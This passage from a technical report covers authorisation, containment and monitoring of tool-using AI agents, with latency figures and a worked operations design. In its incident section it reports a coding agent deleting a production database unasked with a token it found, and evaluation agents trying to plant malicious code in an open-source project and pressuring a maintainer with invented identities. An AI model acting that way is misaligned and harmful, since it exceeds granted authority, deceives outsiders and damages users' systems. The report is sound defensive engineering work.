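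Three model reviewers would also be too few in practice, because they would have no spare time when several requests arrived together. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 0.8 seconds with four reviewers and 0.2 seconds with five. Real requests may be more bunched than random ones. For example, if somebody changes a shared rule so that it flags a common command, all 100 agents could start asking for reviews at once.

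### Whether checking every action is a bottleneck

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should authorise each tool call as the agent makes it, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and trusting it from then on. Security engineers call a check on every access complete mediation. One objection is that these checks would slow agents down, and He and Yu describe lost throughput as a key concern for any check placed in an agent's path.

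For fixed rules, the measurements give little support to this objection. He and Yu's 12.4 ms is about 0.3% of a 3.75-second step, and the Open Agent Passport's 53 ms is about 1.4%. At 53 ms per evaluation, checking the fleet's 1,600 actions a minute would require fewer than two evaluations running at once, on average. Uchibeke tested about 1,000 evaluations at a time but did not test 10,000 or more per second. It would take 37,500 agents, each acting once every 3.75 seconds, to produce 10,000 actions per second.

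The objection is much stronger when a model or a person has to judge every action. Safety Sentry would make each step take 42% longer, so an agent would complete about 30% fewer steps in the same time. The fleet would need about 42 copies of the model, or 267 people each taking ten seconds per decision. Complete mediation doesn't require a model or a person to judge every action, because a fixed rule that allows a harmless file read counts as a check.

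Designs that use extra model calls throughout a task can also be slow. CaMeL, for example, has a model plan the whole task from the user's request alone, then restricts the agent to that plan. Sequeira and Iqbal measured 26.60 seconds per run for CaMeL, compared with 4.30 for Agent-Sentry and 4.26 for Progent. CaMeL had to run its own agent while the other two checked recorded runs, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

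Rules that depend on earlier actions are harder to run at scale. A rule against reading a certain folder needs no memory, so a company can run as many copies of the checker as it likes. A limit on total spending needs a running total, and every copy has to use the same one. Otherwise an agent could spend up to the limit through each copy. Kodathala similarly warns that if two copies of the gateway don't share a record of used messages, the second will accept a signed single-use message that the first has already seen.

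Checking the rules that organisations most need may therefore take longer than the published timings suggest. Version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately, so several small transfers can add up to more than anyone would have approved. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in the next version. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and identify limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

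### Reusing earlier answers

A cache stores an answer so that software can use it again without repeating the work. If a rule allowed an agent to read a file a second ago, the checker could return the same verdict. The stored verdict is reliable only while the action, the policy and the relevant facts stay the same. A careful cache would include all three in its lookup:

```
key = fingerprint(action, policy version, facts the rules used)
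if the cache has a recent verdict for key:
    return that verdict
evaluate the rules, store the verdict and return it
```

The main danger is a stale permission, one that still works after somebody has withdrawn it. If a checker refreshes its copy of the permissions once a minute, an agent that acts every 3.75 seconds could take 16 more actions after losing its access, and 100 such agents could take 1,600. If a login lasts an hour and no service rechecks it, a single agent could take 960.

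Caching the inputs to fixed rules saves too little time to justify the risk of using outdated ones. Removing the Open Agent Passport's 20 ms lookup would shorten the agent's step by about half a percent. Uchibeke's software checks the passport's status on every call and denies the call if the passport is suspended. But if the lookup returns a cached copy, a suspension has no effect until the cache refreshes, so a short refresh time is worth the small delay it adds.

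An access check can read the current policy each time and still be fast. During an AgentWall session, Aravind added a rule denying a certain call, then made that call. AgentWall denied it in 0.371 ms, without restarting the proxy or the agent.

Reusing a reviewer model's stored verdict would save more than a second each time, but the right verdict depends on the conversation. The command that deletes three remote branches may be wrong if the programmer has only said "clean up old branches", but right once they add "yes, on the server too". A lookup key that includes the whole conversation will almost never occur twice, but if the key leaves the conversation out, the harness may reuse an approval that no longer applies.

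A "don't ask again" button has the same problem, because it applies a stored answer to later commands even if the user has since asked for something different.

### Running an action during its review

A harness can also hide the delay by starting the action before the reviewer decides, which computer scientists call speculative execution. The harness runs the command in a copy of the agent's working environment and keeps the copy if the reviewer allows the command. Otherwise, it deletes the copy, leaving the original files unchanged.

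When the command and the review run one after the other, the total time is the sum of their times. When they overlap, the total is the longer of the two, plus the time needed to make the copy and then keep or delete it. Suppose a set of tests takes 20 seconds and the review takes 1.57 seconds. Running them in sequence takes 21.57 seconds, while overlapping them takes about 20, so the review adds almost no time. For a command that takes 0.2 seconds, overlapping reduces the total only from 1.77 to 1.57 seconds, and making the copy could easily take as long as the 0.2 seconds this removes.

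The harness could also let the agent begin its next step with the provisional result. That step takes 3.75 seconds, longer than the review, so the agent would rarely have to wait. But if the reviewer denied the command, the harness would have to delete the result from the agent's context as well as from the disk. Otherwise the agent could still use a password it should never have read.

Caper also runs commands in a copy, but it waits for the results before starting the review. Reading the results makes the review more accurate, but a harness that waits for them can't save as much time as one that starts the review early.

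Another option is to save the old state and then run the command on the real files. Fokou's system records the affected state before a destructive action so it can restore that state if the check was wrong. This also helps with mistakes found later, provided no other program has acted on the changed files.

All these methods depend on being able to undo the action, so they don't work for emails, payments or the branch deletion on the team's server. The team could record where each branch pointed before the deletion, but restoring the branches would not undo what an automated process had already done in response to their removal. The harness has to wait for the verdict before it runs actions like these.

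### Granting access for one task

An agent with a permanent credential can use it even when its current task doesn't call for it. Just-in-time access applies least privilege to the duration of access as well as its scope. The system grants a permission when the agent needs it and removes it soon afterwards.

In He and Yu's design, the agent never holds a credential that can change the cloud infrastructure. The agent proposes a change, and the software checks it. If the software approves, it obtains a credential that is limited to what the change requires and expires when the action is complete. For the branch deletion, an equivalent credential might permit one connection to delete three named branches, if the server supported such narrow permissions.

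Kodathala's gateway stores the long-lived secrets itself. The agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real value into the call after approving it. This avoids issuing a new credential for every action and works with services that offer only one kind of key. But it makes the gateway a more valuable target, because anyone who takes it over gets all the secrets.

These results don't include the time it takes to issue a credential. He and Yu divide their 12.4 ms into fetching context (2.1 ms), evaluating policy (6.8 ms), checking the agent's reason (2.3 ms) and writing the record (1.2 ms). These steps account for all 12.4 ms, so none of it was spent obtaining a credential from the cloud provider. An organisation that plans to issue a credential for every action should measure that delay on its own systems.

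Access can end when a credential expires at a set time or when somebody revokes it early. Expiry works even if everyone has forgotten about it, but revocation works only once notice reaches every service that accepts the credential. A short credential lifetime limits the damage if that notice is late. Neither method necessarily stops an action that has already begun.

Kodathala links expiry to the user's activity. Each user message carries a digital signature, and by default the gateway rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. An accepted message authorises tool calls for a limited period, after which the agent can do nothing through the gateway until the user sends another message. This suits short tasks. For an agent that works overnight, the organisation would have to allow a much longer period, which weakens the protection, or have somebody renew it regularly.

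A system can withdraw an agent's access automatically, because a mistaken withdrawal usually only delays the work. Granting more access needs more care. A tool such as Progent's solver can check whether a change narrows or widens access, so that only wider access has to wait for a person's approval. That delay comes mostly from finding somebody to approve the change, and an organisation can shorten it by deciding in advance which extra permissions a particular task may have.

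Access decisions become harder when an agent's task changes partway through. In a 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, NIST asked how policies could change as an agent's context changes. In February 2026, it also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which according to Uchibeke covers industry standards, community protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

Software can already change a policy between one tool call and the next, as Aravind's test demonstrated. The harder problem is deciding which changes in context should affect an agent's access. Reading an untrusted document is a good reason to narrow access immediately. A request for wider access should have to come from the user, and a signature like Kodathala's can verify that it did, but not what the request permits. If a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab and then to "sort out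 the related ones too", the software can verify the sender in a fraction of a second, but somebody still has to decide which issues the user meant and whether "sort out" includes closing them.

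## Choosing what to permit, what to contain and what to check

Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide what it can reach, how much damage a wrong action could do, and who or what reviews an action before it runs. Weakness in one matters less if the others are strong. In two incidents in 2026, several were weak at once.

### A production database deleted in seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

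Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted a customer's data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It used an access token it found on the user's machine, and the token covered everything in the customer's account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but one made through its API took effect at once. Railway later recovered all the data.

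A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the trouble began in staging, a test copy of the system. Railway offers tokens that work in only one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. A sandbox could also have prevented the deletion by stopping the agent from connecting to Railway or reading the file that held the token.

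It is less clear that a check would have helped. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes a personal assistant whose harness holds every write until he approves it, and argues that such a control would have saved PocketOS. But the agent sent the request with a general-purpose command rather than a tool named "delete database", so Lambert's rule would have caught it only by holding every shell command. A reviewer might then have approved it anyway, since people in Anthropic's study approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

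Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. The delay works whichever route an agent takes, and nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance, as long as someone notices it within two days.

### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

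Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters for the test. Ten in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would do this elsewhere.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than anyone had intended to authorise without having to defeat a control. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems but not people on the internet.

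A list of permitted sites would have helped, but it might not have been enough, because GitHub, where the agent submitted the code, hosts both useful tools and other people's projects. A better rule would allow downloads from GitHub but block posts to it.

A check on outgoing requests could have held those posts for review, but AISI had only general security monitoring. That monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

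AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Better prompts would probably reduce the problem, but they wouldn't remove it, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Least privilege for tasks nobody can predict

In both incidents the agent had far more access than its task required. Least privilege is the obvious remedy, but applying it requires knowing what access the task needs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) uses debugging as an example of a task where nobody can know in advance which files the agent will need to read, change or run. The paper concludes that the policy often has to change while the agent works, which means planted text can influence the policy as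 well as the agent. It suggests letting a model judge proposed changes, but showing that model only short structured descriptions instead of raw emails and web pages.

Existing tests may hide this difficulty. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so a system with fixed rules can score well there and still fail at open-ended work.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that agents borrow access and pay for it from a budget. An agent starts with a small permanent set of permissions, the baseline. It can borrow more within an envelope that its owner sets, and each loan expires. A ceiling forbids certain combinations at any price. While the agent holds borrowed permissions, its budget falls each minute by

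*s* × (the sum of *h* × *w* over all borrowed permissions).

Here *w* is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. If a session has a share φ of these three properties, *s* = 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The software that issues permissions refuses any permission that would add the third. A property stays with the session after the permission expires, because the information is still in the agent's context.

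Suppose an agent that reads public bug reports, which are untrusted input, must fix a public project. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The model receives these rates before it chooses. If it reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both permissions, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units.

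The proposal has not been tested experimentally. The paper includes a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and states that it should not be treated as an empirical result. In the simulation, planted text instructs an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent's budget allows it to access eight private repositories, but the ceiling blocks publication whatever the budget.

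Parkinson and colleagues prove that total borrowed power, multiplied by the time the agent holds it, can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and approved top-ups, though delays in withdrawing access can add a little. This limits exposure, but a secret can leak in seconds, so they would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. The proof also assumes that the issuing software creates every credential. A forgotten token on a disk, like the one in the PocketOS case, wouldn't be counted in the total.

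### Whether models respond to the price of access

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the idea, whether a model picks less powerful tools when it can see how powerful each one is. It used 544 tasks from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

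The researchers added a label to each tool with its class and a cost from 1 to 10. There was no budget, so a model could ignore the labels at no cost to itself. They also tried a written instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry failed tools. Of the eight models, Qwen3.5-397B improved the most:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
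|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the model's use of powerful tools until it had tried each ordinary tool once. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead of privilege had no such effect, so the privilege information made a difference. Labels and instruction together raised safe completion for seven of the eight models, but the instruction alone worked better for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

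The instruction is to retry, which always works in this benchmark but would probably help less during a long outage. Even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, so a deployer who can't accept that rate has to withhold the tool. Parkinson and colleagues likewise describe visible privilege as a complement to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

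### Contain or inspect

Suppose an agent attempts *n* dangerous actions, a share *m* of them gets past the checks, and each of those does damage *d* on average. The expected loss is

*n* × *m* × *d*.

Inspection lowers the miss rate *m*, and containment lowers the possible damage *d*. Damage is usually easier to estimate because a deployer can list what a credential gives access to, whereas measured miss rates for a single reviewer have ranged from 17% to 81% depending on the test. It therefore makes sense to contain the agent first, until the worst single action it could take is tolerable, and then to inspect the actions it can still take.

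Containment makes some legitimate work fail, and somebody then has to widen the boundary. It also can't help when the task itself needs the dangerous access. An agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to send email, and only inspection can distinguish a good message from a bad one. Inspection takes time, and it sometimes blocks good actions and allows bad ones.

OpenAI (2026) combines the two when its own staff use Codex. Besides the sandbox, a network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Some common commands that only display information, such as those for viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval. Administrators set the main requirements, which users can't override.

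### Sort actions by name or by consequence

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools into read, write and delete. By default, read tools run freely and the others require the user's approval. Administrators can set this up quickly and users can understand it, but it depends on each tool doing only one kind of thing, and a shell can do all three. The same operation can also have different consequences depending on how it is run. For example, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API gave them none.

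Sorting actions by consequence avoids this. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides them into those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for with effort or money, and those with no remedy. A change to a timeout setting can be undone exactly, a wrong payment may be recoverable with effort, and a leaked password can't be made secret again.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar ranking and treats reads as trivially reversible. That is true for the system the agent reads from, but an agent that has read a password may disclose it later, so access to secrets needs stricter controls than other reads. Rules should also be able to distinguish actions of the same type by how much they affect, such as deleting one temporary file and deleting a table of customers.

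Sorting by consequence takes more work because somebody has to find out what each system can undo and keep the answer up to date. If backups quietly stop running, a reversible deletion becomes permanent even though no rule has changed. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends recording each decision in a table with an accountable person, the remaining risk and an expiry date. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) assigns unclassified actions to the most severe class that could apply.

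### Block or only record

Observe-only mode, like Google's dry-run mode, records a checker's verdicts without blocking anything, so a team can measure false alarms on real work before they can do any harm. If the checker wrongly flags none of 3,000 harmless actions, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. This follows from a rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* harmless actions with no false alarms. The estimate holds only if later work resembles the trial.

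However, dangerous actions also run during a trial. The agent never receives a denial, so you can't learn from the trial how it would respond to one.

Recording every action and reacting quickly is a weak substitute for blocking when actions are irreversible. Mohammadi simulated a circuit breaker that stopped a group of purchasing agents once their losses reached a limit. Final losses were 1.03 times the limit when loss information was instant, but 2.2 times the limit when it was delayed by 50 time steps, because the agents kept buying in the meantime. A deployer can reasonably start with observe-only rules for actions that are easy to undo, but should block irreversible ones from the first day.

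### When the checker is unavailable

A system fails open if actions still run when the checker is down, and fails closed if they stop. If a checker is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, a system that fails closed loses that much working time. One that fails open runs actions without review for the same period, and an attacker who can cause the outage can choose when it happens.

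Failing closed (blocking actions when the checker can't run) is usually better, but it can be harmful for an agent that repairs computer systems. If the checker runs on the system that has broken, the agent can't fix the fault that is blocking it, so people need a separate way to access the system.

As in Microsoft's toolkit, a missing rule can have the opposite effect to an outage. If GitLab's rule service keeps failing, the agent gets no tools at all. But GitLab's documentation for this feature, which is still in beta, states that the agent can run a tool without asking if the tool has no rule at any level. Lambert's assistant, by contrast, treats any tool as a write tool unless its description marks it as read-only. The drawback is that his assistant can't change anything while he is away.

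### One central checker or many local ones

Local checkers are fast, keep working when the network fails and can use details of the agent's task. But they can't enforce a limit on the agents' combined actions. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, the local checks approved every order and losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. Losses stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with 1,000.

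A central ledger prevented this. Before each order, it estimated the possible loss and allowed the order only if

reserved losses + committed losses + new estimate ≤ budget.

The ledger checked the total and reserved the amount in one indivisible step, so two agents couldn't use the same part of the budget. Average losses came to 0.48 times the limit because the ledger charged a cautious estimate of 52% of each order's value, while the average loss was 25% (25/52 is about 0.48). Because of this caution, the ledger admitted only 14% of the orders in the burst and left little budget for ordinary orders afterwards. When Mohammadi halved the estimates, 32% of runs exceeded the limit.

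*Access Control for Agentic AI* includes a proof that such reservations keep a task within its budget, regardless of retries and sub-agents. Limiting several tasks together requires a shared budget.

A central ledger adds a network trip to each action and can stop every agent if it fails. Dividing the budget in advance would avoid both problems, but each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, too little for a typical $15,000 order. A reasonable compromise is to apply rules for single actions locally and track totals centrally.

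### A worked design for an operations agent

Suppose a company uses several copies of an agent to keep 40 online services running. The agents read logs, edit configuration, restart services and delete old data. They have a narrow tool for each of these tasks and no general shell, because a shell would let them do all four through a single tool. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out their tool calls.

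| Action | Access | Containment | Who decides | If the checker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Services named in the alert, for one hour | Secrets removed first, no internet access | Fixed rules | Continue under the last saved rules until the hour ends |
| Edit configuration | Listed settings of those services | Test copy first, automatic rollback | Fixed rules and a reviewer model, or a person for unlisted settings | Stop and keep the draft |
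| Restart services | Those services | One copy at a time, ten restarts an hour across all agents | Fixed rules and a central counter | Stop, except for three restarts reserved in advance |
| Delete data | None, the agent can only propose | Seven-day undo, backups under other credentials | A person | Stop |

The agent reads logs too often for a person to approve each read. The fault may also be outside the service named in the alert, so the rules give the agent temporary access to the logs of any service directly connected to that one. The agent asks the engineer on call for access to any others.

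Log entries are untrusted input because they can contain text written by strangers. If they also held customer data, the ceiling in elastic least privilege would forbid the agent from changing anything in the same session. A filter therefore removes passwords and customer details before the agent reads the logs. Because the filter will miss some, the agent has no internet access. If the checker fails, the agent can keep reading under saved rules to diagnose the fault. At worst, it reads for up to an hour after somebody has withdrawn its access.

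**Editing configuration.** An old setting is easy to restore, but a bad one can do damage before that happens. Each change runs on a test copy first, and software restores the previous version if error rates rise. Fixed rules let the agent change listed settings, such as timeouts, within set ranges. Whether a longer timeout is sensible depends on the problem, so a reviewer model compares the change with the alert that prompted it. The reviewer sees only the change and the alert, because the logs could contain planted text. Even with approval, the agent can't change settings that control access, logging or its own rules. An engineer has to change those directly.

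**Restarting services.** A restart interrupts requests in progress, but users barely notice if other copies of the service are healthy. Ordinary code can check whether they are, so using a model would only add delay and errors. The central counter is there because one faulty update could prompt every agent to restart something at once.

The counter sets aside three of the ten hourly restarts for the login service, the payment service and the checker. Local software can use these when the counter is down, and the total still can't exceed ten. Giving all 40 services an emergency restart would be riskier, since the counter is most likely to fail during a wider breakdown, when all of them might use theirs. The engineer on call can restart anything else by hand.

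**Deleting data.** The agent has no credential that can delete. It submits a proposal that names the exact dataset, its size and when anyone last used it. If an engineer approves, a separate program moves the data to a holding area and deletes it after seven days. Engineers may sometimes approve a wrong deletion, so most of the protection comes from being able to undo it during those seven days. Two days would be too short, because data moved late on Friday would be gone by Sunday evening, before most staff had returned. Keeping the data for a week takes up storage, so the holding area has to be on another disk if the deletion is meant to free up space.

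Suppose the agents take 1,000 actions a day: 940 reads, 40 edits, 18 restarts and two deletions. If a quarter of the edits and both deletions need a person's approval, engineers would handle about 12 approvals a day, which is few enough to read properly.

For the first two weeks, every edit needs an engineer's approval. The company records the verdicts of the rules and the reviewer model without acting on them, and compares them with the engineer's decisions. The limits on restarts and deletions apply from the start. Each row of the table has a named owner and expires after six months. The deletion row also lapses if a backup test fails.
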